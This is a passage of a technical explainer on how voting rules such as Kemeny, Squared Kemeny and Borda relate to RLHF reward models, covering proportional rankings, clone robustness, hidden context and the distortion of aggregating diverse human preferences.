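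Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally common, the population is evenly split on every pair, so a panel's majorities are due to chance. With three responses, the probability of a majority cycle rises from 5.6% for three annotators to about 8.8% for a very large number. Voters in real elections usually have more structured opinions than this model assumes.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully represent human preferences, because a single set of scores cannot reproduce a cycle. Under the Luce model, a small panel's majorities can form cycles, but those of the population it was drawn from cannot. Liu and colleagues also note that annotators usually rank only a few responses. But a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, and a small panel's majorities over all of them would probably contain cycles. Neither the theorem nor the election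 data shows how often a large population would have cyclic preferences over AI responses.

### When more than half agree

If more than half of users submit the same ranking, Kemeny returns it regardless of what the others submit. A majority supports that ranking's order for every pair of alternatives, so reversing any pair would add more disagreements than it removed. The result is therefore the same whether 51% or 100% of users submit that ranking.

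Borda does not always return the majority's ranking. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three of five annotators rank C, A, B and the other two rank A, B, C. Kemeny returns C, A, B, but Borda puts A first, with seven points to C's six. When two groups have exactly opposite rankings, though, Borda also returns the larger group's ranking.

The Kemeny rule can follow one ranking closely even when that ranking has less than half the weight. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income per person, air quality and sunshine, with weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The top five cities in the Kemeny ranking were the top five by income, in the same order. They included Dublin and Zurich, both among the five least sunny cities.

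### Averaging rankings

In 1959, John Kemeny proposed a second rule alongside the one that bears his name. It squares each swap distance before adding them up, so it heavily penalizes a ranking that is very far from some users' preferences. Later researchers largely ignored it. In 1978, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick dismissed it because it does not always respect majority preferences. Lederer and colleagues revived it as the Squared Kemeny rule, arguing that departing from majority preferences is an advantage when every group should have some influence.

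In the 60/40 example, squaring changes the result:

| Ranking | Swaps from the 60 | Swaps from the 40 | Kemeny total | Squared Kemeny total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 3 | 120 | 360 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 140 | 220 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 2 | 140 | 220 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 160 | 280 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 160 | 280 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0 | 180 | 540 |

The rankings A, C, B and B, A, C tie for the lowest total squared distance. Each is one swap from the majority's ranking and two from the minority's. Minimizing squared distances produces an average. On a direct path between the two camps, a ranking x swaps from the 60 is 3 − x swaps from the 40. Kemeny minimizes 60x + 40(3 − x), which is lowest at x = 0. Squared Kemeny minimizes 60x² + 40(3 − x)², which is lowest at x = 1.2, so the best whole number of swaps is 1.

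Lederer and colleagues call this property 2-Rankings-Proportionality. If users submit only two different rankings, the result must agree with each ranking on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that ranking's share of users, rounded to a whole number of pairs. They prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies this axiom and three others. Neutrality means that the names of the alternatives don't matter. Reinforcement means that if two groups' results have rankings in common, the combined group gets exactly those rankings. Continuity means that a large enough group can outweigh any other.

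Squared Kemeny also uses information that pooled win rates leave out. Suppose a third of users rank A, B, C and the rest are evenly spread over the other five rankings. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60% to 40%, as in the example with two camps. Kemeny returns A, B, C for both populations. Squared Kemeny returns A, B, C for the spread-out population but a compromise for the two camps. It needs each user's full ranking to distinguish them, so it would not work on anonymous comparisons like those in many AI training datasets.

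### How much protection does averaging give?

With more than two rankings, the guarantees are weaker. Lederer and colleagues prove that if a share α of users submit the same ranking, the Squared Kemeny result differs from it on at most √((1 − α)/α) of all pairs. If 80% of users submit the same ranking, the limit is 50% of pairs, and if 60% do, it is 82%. When the share is half or less, the formula gives 100% or more, so it guarantees no agreement.

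A second bound covers any group of users, even if its members disagree. If the group makes up a fraction α of all users and there are many alternatives, its members' rankings differ from the result on an average of at most about √(1/(4α)) of all pairs. For a group of 40%, this limit is 79% of pairs, whereas an exactly proportional result would differ on at most 60% from a ranking shared by the whole group. For groups of 25% or less, this bound guarantees nothing either.

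Results are usually much better than these worst cases. One simulation placed ten alternatives at random in a square and ranked them for each user from nearest to furthest. Thirty users were clustered near one corner and ten near the opposite corner. Over 100 runs, Kemeny's rankings matched positions inside the larger cluster, while Squared Kemeny's matched positions between the clusters, closer to the larger one.

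Another simulation measured the average distance for the worst-served group of each size. Kemeny did slightly better for groups that included nearly everyone, because it minimizes the average distance over all users. Squared Kemeny did better on average for groups below about 80% of users, and its advantage was largest for small groups.

But a small group can still disagree with the resulting ranking on every pair of alternatives. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) gives an example with five alternatives in which Squared Kemeny returns the exact reverse of a ranking that 10% of users submitted. Five alternatives form ten pairs, so a proportional result would agree with these users on at least one.

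Lederer then designed a rule that guarantees this, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, under which groups lose influence as they use it. Each group starts with a budget equal to its share of all the pairs. The rule repeatedly places the alternative with the most Borda points, counting each group's points in proportion to its remaining budget. After each placement, it deducts a total equal to the number of alternatives still below the one just placed. Each group's deduction is proportional to the points it contributed, up to what it has left.

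In the 60/40 example there are three pairs, so the 60 start with a budget of 1.8 and the 40 with 1.2. A has the most points and takes first place, at a price of 2. The 40 gave A no points, so they keep their 1.2, while the 60 spend their entire 1.8. Only the 40 have budget left, so they decide the next place and choose C over B, which makes the final ranking A, C, B.

Lederer proves that if a share α of users have the same ranking, the resulting ranking agrees with theirs on at least a share α of all pairs, rounded down. A more complex version, the Flow-adjusting Borda rule, extends this to groups whose members have different rankings. For a group that makes up a share α of users, at least a share α of the pairs in the resulting ranking match the view of at least one member, though not necessarily the same member for each pair.

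*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies proportional rankings for repeated decisions. The goal is one linear scoring rule that can rank each new batch of items, so users don't have to rank every batch themselves. One option in the paper is to choose the rule with the lowest expected Squared Kemeny total.

### Rankings that nobody holds

A proportional ranking may match nobody's actual view, which is one objection to using it. None of the 100 users submitted A, C, B or B, A, C. But a majority ranking can also match nobody's view. Suppose three users submit the rankings B, A, C, D; A, C, B, D; and A, B, D, C. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, D, which none of them submitted, but it is one swap from each of their rankings and seems a reasonable summary. Squared Kemeny also never reverses a pair on which everyone agrees, so at least one user supports the order of each pair in its result.

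A compromise can also leave users better off than the objection suggests. In another of Lederer's examples, 60% of users rank A, B, C, D, E and 40% rank D, E, A, C, B. The Proportional Sequential Borda rule returns A, D, B, E, C, which agrees with the majority on seven of the ten pairs and with the minority on six. The Kemeny rule would return the majority's ranking, which agrees with the minority on only three pairs.

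A more serious problem is that counting pairs ignores how people will use the ranking. In the three-alternative example, both camps put B second, but the ranking A, C, B puts it last. On a hotel website, where people can scroll through the list, the minority may still benefit from seeing C higher up. If a language model gives everyone only the top response, however, A, C, B has the same effect as the majority's ranking, and the minority gains nothing. B, A, C would give everyone their second choice. Squared Kemeny treats A, C, B and B, A, C as equally good, and the Proportional Sequential Borda rule picks A, C, B. Sharing first place between the camps requires something other than a single ranking, such as a lottery over responses.

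For questions of fact, the majority ranking is usually the better choice if mistakes are independent and most people are more often right than wrong. If 60 workers rank countries correctly by population and 40 read the scale upside down, a proportional ranking would put at least one pair in the wrong order to accommodate the 40 reversed rankings. Lederer and colleagues also consider majority rule appropriate for elections, where only one candidate can take office.

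The choice of rule matters less when users mostly agree or their preferences are spread around a common center. The two rules returned very similar rankings when Lederer and colleagues placed users evenly across a disc, and also when they used real data about breakfast foods.

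## What ranking does a reward model learn from people who disagree?

A reward model gives each response a single score, so training it on the preferences of people who disagree always produces a consensus ranking. When the scores can take any values, that ranking is the Borda order, which sometimes puts a response first even though most users prefer another. The ranking also depends on which responses people compare, how the developer combines their votes, and how the model represents text.

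Suppose 55 of 100 users rank three responses A > B > C, and the other 45 rank them B > C > A. The table compares the pooled win rates with the predictions of a fitted Bradley-Terry model, with A's reward set to 0.

| Response | Actual win rates | Borda score | Reward | Predicted win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 0.55 | 0 | 37% over B, 73% over C |
| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 0.725 | 0.53 | 63% over A, 82% over C |
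| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 0.225 | −0.99 | 27% over A, 18% over B |

A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, but B gets the highest reward.

### Why rewards follow Borda scores

The proof covers the responses to one prompt. It assumes that people compare every pair equally often, that there are enough comparisons to reveal the true pooled win rates, and that the reward model can assign any reward to each response.

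1. Training looks for the rewards with the lowest loss. A small increase in A's reward changes the loss on the pair A and B in proportion to the predicted win rate of A over B minus the actual one.
2. At the lowest loss, no small change to A's reward can help, so these differences add up to zero across A's opponents. A's average predicted win rate therefore equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. The same holds for every other response.
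3. A higher reward raises a response's predicted win rate against every opponent, and so raises the average. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse is also true.

Step 3 requires every response to be compared with the same set of responses. Counting each response's comparison with itself as a tie achieves this without changing the order.

The table shows that the fit can get the averages right but an important pair wrong. The model overestimates by 18 percentage points how often B beats A, and underestimates by the same amount how often B beats C.

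Developers often add a penalty on large rewards, because otherwise a response that won every comparison would get an infinite reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this penalty doesn't change the ranking. With the penalty, each response's Borda score equals its average predicted win rate plus a constant times its reward. Both terms increase with the reward, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

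Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford, but they all assumed that the real win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form, without that assumption. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied it to RLHF.

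They describe the problem as one of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator received, the date, and momentary errors of judgment. Whatever the hidden context is, fitting the reward model averages over it using the Borda rule.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but could seriously harm low-income students. The comparisons do not record how much each group cares.

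In the 55/45 example, the Borda result is easier to defend because every user ranks B first or second, while 45 users rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, and note the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses over distinctive ones.

However, B comes first because it beats C so easily. Without C, A would come first by 55 to 45. C can change the order of A and B because Borda does not satisfy Arrow's independence condition.

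*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the fitted reward also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. If annotators compared A with B and A with C, but never B with C, the fit would put A about 0.2 above both, even though the users' preferences hadn't changed.

Once the rewards are fixed, the best policy under the standard RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to

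original probability × e^(reward / k),

where k is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the three responses start out equally likely, B's probability rises to 55% when k = 1 and to 99.5% when k = 0.1.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers have several annotators judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the 55/45 example, the training data would then always show A beating B and C, and B beating C. Each win rate is 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the share of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule, which puts A first.

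Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that this change gives the reward model three properties:

- **Majority consistency:** a response that more than half of users rank first gets the highest reward.
- **Condorcet consistency:** a response that beats every other by a majority gets the highest reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rewards follow it.

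The result holds only if the reward model can give each response any score. It also describes the majority preference among annotators, which may differ from the majority preference among users. A majority of five randomly chosen users will prefer A to B only 59% of the time. Many datasets have just one annotator per pair, which rules out a majority vote.

Xiao and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF satisfies the last two properties when each comparison has a single annotator. But the majority for each comparison is then one person's choice. If a different randomly chosen user judged each pair in the example, A would come first 30% of the time, B would come first 45% of the time, and the three labels would form a cycle the other 25% of the time, leaving all three responses tied.

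Majority labels, like the Copeland rule, don't account for the size of the majority. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI systems use majority labels anyway, treating the minority's votes as noise.

Even without majority labels, a single score per response could represent the majority's order here, such as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Liu and colleagues distinguish cases like this one, where a suitable reward exists but the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe the win rates, from cases where a cycle rules out any suitable reward.

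### Near-duplicate responses

Borda scores also change when a dataset contains several versions of the same response. Suppose the 55/45 example has nine near-identical versions of B, and users choose between them at random. Each version beats C every time and loses to A 55% of the time, but wins only half its comparisons with the other eight versions. Its average win rate is 0.545, just below A's 0.55, so A comes first. Nine versions of A would also put A first, while extra versions of C would increase B's lead.

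Language models easily produce such duplicates, because many of their responses to a prompt are rewordings of a few common answers. Developers can remove exact copies, but it is harder to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response similar enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards by as little as desired, and the two similar responses get nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property.

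Their solution gives less weight to responses that have close neighbors. It represents each response as a point in a space of possible responses and sets its weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. It then multiplies the loss on each pair by both responses' weights.

For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third at (0.9, 1) gives the two similar responses a combined weight of 0.42, while the weights of the other two fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with nine versions of B, B would come first again if those versions shared the weight that B had alone.

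The researchers tested this on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". An AI model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward until near-duplicates were added, and then art did. With the weighted fit, the rewards stayed roughly the same.

This shows that duplicates can matter, but not how often they do in real data. The developer must also decide how to measure similarity. If the measure rates two answers as similar because they share a topic, it may reduce the weight of a disagreement that users care about.

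### Reversing a unanimous preference

If every user prefers one response to another, the Borda rule always ranks the preferred response higher. A real reward model may not, because it calculates scores from features of the text, so a change that improves the fit for one response also affects the scores of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Their counterexample has the same two opposing rankings as the 60/40 example. To make it concrete, suppose the features are detail and clarity:

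| Response | Detail | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Sixty users value detail and clarity equally, so they rank A, B, C. The other 40 care only about having less detail, so they rank C, B, A. As before, the best-fitting rewards are 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so the gap between A and B must equal the gap between B and C. A and B differ only in detail, while B and C also differ in clarity, so the gaps can be equal only if clarity has a weight of zero.

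Both groups would prefer a version of C with slightly less detail and much better clarity. The 60 users would prefer it because the gain in clarity is larger than the loss of detail, and the 40 would prefer it because it has less detail. But the reward model would score it lower than C, because its score falls when detail is lost and doesn't rise when clarity improves.

Adding this response to the training data may not correct the mistake. In the original counterexample, each of the three responses has a near-copy, which keeps the weights almost the same. The two versions of C are so similar that even a unanimous preference between them barely affects the fit.

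Ge and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur with a wide range of loss functions. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the result to some more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer and any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters are suitably bounded. Three users are enough for a reversal in both cases. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result also holds for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

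Their explanation is that disagreement limits how large the rewards can be. If users agreed on everything, the model could keep increasing all its weights to fit every comparison better. When they disagree, large reward gaps increase the loss for one side or the other. This effectively limits the weights, so training prioritizes fitting common comparisons and comparisons between responses that differ greatly.

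Complete agreement is unlikely among many annotators, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the result also applies to developers who judge responses by a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If each principle is treated as a voter, a response can be better on every principle and still receive a lower reward.

### Two repairs from late 2026

These proofs rely on specially chosen responses, so they don't show how often reversals happen. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, October 2026) measured how often they occur in one dataset and proposed a repair. In each vote, five people had ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The paper repeatedly sampled 500 votes and calculated rewards from 768 features of the text.

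The proposed fix adds a separate correction, called slack, to each response's reward. Suppose responses A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward on that feature can produce only the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. Raising B's reward by 1.001 also makes the ranking B, C, A possible.

The method finds the smallest total correction that makes the rewards follow every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as it can keep after breaking any cycles. It works for any set of user preferences. However, each correction applies to only one response in the dataset, so there is none for a new response. A second version therefore also penalizes the feature-based part of the reward whenever that part orders a pair of responses wrongly.

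The table shows how often the features alone gave the wrong order, without the corrections:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 2,979 seconds |
| Smallest correction | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 309 seconds |
| Correction plus penalty | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 722 seconds |

The second version also needed about 20% more total correction than the first. Both were far more accurate than Bradley-Terry, but the researchers tested them on the same preferences they had used for fitting. With 768 adjustable weights and only six pairs per vote, a close fit doesn't guarantee good predictions about new responses. Like majority labels, the method also has the drawback of treating a majority of three out of five the same as one of four out of five.

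In the November version of their paper, Hollender and Kraiczy address the problem through the data instead. They prove that a reward based on a weighted sum of features never reverses a unanimous preference if at least two users have distinct preferences and the data meet two conditions. The differences between the compared responses must all have the same length, and they must point equally often in every direction of the feature space.

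Making the lengths equal is a simple calculation, but covering every direction may require new comparisons. The guarantee assumes perfectly even coverage, and the researchers have not yet worked out how many comparisons would get close enough to that. Even with equal coverage, reversals can still occur when the lengths vary.

Even with ideal data, the rewards may not follow the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the rewards should. If two groups want opposite things, following the majority reverses the result when one group grows from 49% to 51%. Many developers might prefer a gradual change.

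### Richer representations and cycles

More detailed features let a restricted reward model distinguish more responses, but they can also reveal preference cycles that no set of scores can reproduce.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response has two features, with values (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C.

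A and C have the same first feature, so a reward model that uses only that feature must give them the same reward. It therefore predicts an even split between them, although two thirds of users prefer C.

With both features, the model can distinguish all three responses. To match the win rates, A's reward would have to be ln 2, or about 0.69, above B's, B's the same amount above C's, and C's the same amount above A's. A's reward would then have to be 2.08 above itself, which is impossible. The model fits the win rates best by giving all three responses the same reward, which predicts an even split on every pair.

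Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error always has two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical, and agreement cost arises because no single score can match the remaining preferences. In the example, the second feature replaces all the embedding loss with an equal amount of agreement cost.

The researchers measured both parts using joke ratings from the Jester dataset, sushi rankings, and human judgments of AI conversations from MT-Bench. As they made the representation more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They found the same pattern with direct preference optimization.

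A more detailed representation can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows, provided it keeps all the earlier distinctions, so adding detail does not have to make a reward model worse. If the model fits the same preferences as well as its representation allows, added detail can only lower the total error or leave it unchanged. Any increase must come from an imperfect fit or from extra limits on the scores. Cycles alone cannot cause an increase, but they do set a minimum error that no amount of detail can remove.

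Developers usually train the features and the scores together. Dong and colleagues show that this is not guaranteed to find the best level of detail.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

A single score doesn't show whether users broadly agree about a response or are sharply divided. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which instead estimates a range of possible utilities for each response.

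One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The predicted chance that A beats B is

Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) ).

The first version is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each alternative. The second, called categorical, lists possible utility levels and estimates the probability of each, so it can represent a response that some people love and others hate.

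The spread does not represent uncertainty from a lack of data, so it need not disappear as the dataset grows. The researchers summarize it with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² near 1 means that the text explains most of the variation in utility, while a low value suggests that hidden context matters.

They tested the method on HH, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The reward model did not know which instruction applied to each comparison. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The categorical version showed the same pattern, with values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

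The researchers then used the spread to score responses more cautiously. Each response's score was based on the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution, so a response that did very badly by one standard got a low score. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one (the jailbreak rate) and how often it matched annotators' choice of the more helpful response (helpfulness accuracy).

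| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

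Estimating a distribution reduced the jailbreak rate only when combined with the cautious score. With that score, the categorical version nearly halved the jailbreak rate relative to the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. These tests measured which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

The hidden context in this experiment was a known difference in instructions. With ordinary annotators, a wide spread could mean that they want different things or that each is inconsistent, since both count as hidden context. The method also uses only pooled win rates, which cannot always distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from a committed minority among indifferent users. It can identify responses worth investigating, but finding out who disagrees requires comparisons linked to individual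 users.

### Leaderboards of AI models

The alternatives can also be whole AI models. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models, has used Bradley-Terry scores to turn their pooled votes into a leaderboard. The ranking on such a leaderboard can depend on who votes, which models face each other, and how many similar models take part.

Suppose A, B and C in the 55/45 example are AI models, and each pair is compared equally often. B leads the overall ranking, but if each group had its own leaderboard, A would be first on one and last on the other. A leads overall only if its supporters make up more than two thirds of the voters. If their share rose from 55% to 70%, A would overtake B without any voter changing their mind.

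The regional differences in PRISM's model rankings suggest that real leaderboards could vary in this way, though chance may explain some of those differences.

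## What do comparisons fail to show about users' welfare?

A comparison shows which of two alternatives a user prefers, but not how strongly. Counting comparisons can therefore rank an alternative that most users slightly prefer above one that the rest strongly prefer.

An alternative's utility measures how much it is worth to a user. Suppose 60 users have a utility of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, while the other 40 have 0 for A and 1 for B. A's average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, and B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Yet A wins a majority vote by 60 to 40. With two alternatives, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all follow the majority.

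### How noise reveals strength

Users who sometimes choose against their own preference give away some information about its strength, because they do so more often when the two alternatives are close. In the usual model, a user picks A over B with probability

σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))),

where u is the user's utility and β is choice sharpness. A high β means that the user almost always picks the alternative with the higher utility.

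| Choice sharpness β | The 60 pick A | The 40 pick A | Pooled win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 37.6% |
| 20 | 88.1% | Almost never | 52.8% |
| No noise | Always | Never | 60% |

At β = 1, B wins, as its higher average utility would suggest. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when β is small, the pooled win rate is close to

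½ + (β/4) × (average utility of A − average utility of B).

This gives 41.5% at β = 1, close to the true 42.3%. At β = 20, the 40 users would pick B almost every time even if they valued it only 0.3 more than A, so any preference beyond that has almost no effect on their choices. A takes the lead once β exceeds about 16.

Noise also increases the number of comparisons needed. At β = 0.1, it takes about 14,000 comparisons to put A's win rate two standard errors below one half, compared with about 170 at β = 1.

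### Same win rates, different welfare

Now suppose that all 100 users value A 0.0057 more than B. At β = 20, A's pooled win rate is again 52.8%. If each user makes one anonymous comparison, the two populations give identical data, but B is much better for the first population and A is very slightly better for the second.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the curve linking utility gaps to choices is not a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least two types of user and any continuous choice model, no method can reliably learn the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons.

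They also show that a compromise can win without being the best on average. Three equally common types of user judge summaries. One type values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have an average utility of 1, while long and short summaries each average 1.33. But at β = 1, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths, so they get the highest reward.

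### How large can the loss be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss using distortion, an idea from voting theory. For a method f,

distortion(f) = sup [ highest average utility of any alternative / average utility that f delivers ],

where sup means the worst case over all populations, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. Choosing A in the example gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.36 = 1.94, so any method that does so has a distortion of at least 1.94.

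Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison and there are many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Borda's distortion is strictly higher than this limit, but at most its square. The table gives values calculated from their formulas:

| β | How often users pick an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit for every method | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
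|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |
| 20 | Almost always | 10.0 | 17.7 | 100 |

Gölz and colleagues give the example of β = 4.6, where Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves a distortion of 2.34. This guarantees users at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Without noise, Borda's distortion is infinite.

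The proof of the general limit uses a population whose comparisons reveal nothing. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of users value one special alternative at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 97.7% value the special alternative at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group picks the special alternative 99% of the time and the large group picks it 48.9% of the time, so the special alternative wins half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other alternatives also split evenly.

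Every comparison looks like a coin toss, so no method can identify the special alternative. For any method, some labeling of the alternatives makes it nearly always pick an ordinary one. Users then get an average utility of 0.0098 instead of 0.0229, a ratio of 2.34.

This ratio comes from the shape of the curve. At β = 4.6, a very weak preference shifts a user's choice probability by about 1.15 per unit of utility, while a gap of 1 shifts it by 0.49. Gölz and colleagues use the same two slopes to bound every pooled win rate between two straight-line functions of average utility. The ratio is squared for Borda because they need this step twice, once to compare the winner with a typical alternative and once to compare it with the best one.

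If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle do better by using the links between that user's answers. But the same limit still applies to Borda and to any other rule that rarely picks an alternative that loses every majority contest.

### When the policy must stay near a reference model

When RLHF doesn't penalize moving away from the reference model (the language model before this training), it chooses the Borda winner, so Borda's bounds apply. The losses can be much larger with the penalty, and distortion then compares RLHF's policy with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model.

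Gölz and colleagues' proof uses a case like this one, with β = 10:

| Response | Value to 99.95% of users | Value to the other 0.05% | Average utility | Win rate over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.035% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.050% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9995 | – |

The reference model almost never produces Z, so a policy that stays close to it must put nearly all its probability on X and Y. X wins 73% of direct comparisons with Y. But if Z appears in the data thousands of times as often as either of them, their rewards depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. Y loses to Z slightly less often, so it gets the higher reward, and RLHF shifts almost all the probability to Y. Average utility would be about 220 times as high with X. In this construction, that ratio grows roughly as e^β / (10β), so it is only about 3 at β = 5.

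The loss has no upper limit if the dataset mostly pairs each response with particular others. Suppose β = 5 and all users value the first response at 0.333. One third of them value the second response at 0, and the rest value it at 0.488. The second response wins 51% of comparisons with the first, although its average utility is only 0.325. Each further response is worth nothing to the group that valued the previous one most, and the other two groups value it slightly more than the previous one. If annotators compare almost only neighboring responses, the rewards rise from each response to the next while average utility falls towards zero.

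Later work suggests that disagreement alone does not cause these extreme losses. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. They trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference model produces. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sources. If the frequencies match, distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Z is an extreme case because it dominates the comparison data but the reference model hardly ever produces it.

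### What the worst case means in practice

Neither upper nor lower bounds on distortion give the loss in a typical system. An upper bound limits distortion for every population that fits the assumptions, while a lower bound shows only that at least one population has at least that much distortion, and that population may look nothing like real users.

A large ratio can also come with a small difference. In the coin-toss population, the best alternative is 2.34 times as good as the others, but the difference is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 60/40 example, the ratio is smaller, at 1.94, but the difference is 0.34.

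Real systems can also do worse than the upper bounds, because the bounds leave out errors from limited data, restricted reward models and new prompts. The bounds rest on the same idealized assumptions as the proof that rewards follow Borda scores.

There is some evidence that the Borda ranking differs from the ranking by average utility in practice. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated the utility of each answer for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda ranked "not too likely" first, while average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. They found similar differences in other Pew surveys. But these utilities depend on an assumed choice model, and the survey asked people about their own plans, not about a choice that everyone would share.

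### What two comparisons per user recover

Asking each user the same question twice separates the two populations that looked identical at β = 20. If the two answers are independent, 47% of users pick A both times in the 60/40 population, compared with 28% in the population where everyone slightly prefers A. But repetition doesn't show how strong the strongest preferences are, since the 40 who prefer B would answer B twice whether they valued it 1 more than A or only 0.5 more.

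Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same user to correct the training of a single policy. If d is the average utility gap multiplied by β, and V is the variance of these scaled gaps across users, the pooled win rate is approximately

σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × V,

where σ″ measures how the logistic curve bends. Ordinary training uses only the first term. In the 60/40 example at β = 1, the first term gives 41.6% and both together give 42.2%, close to the true 42.3%. At β = 20, however, the formula gives about 7% instead of 52.8%, so the correction suits mild disagreement better than strong, sharp preferences.

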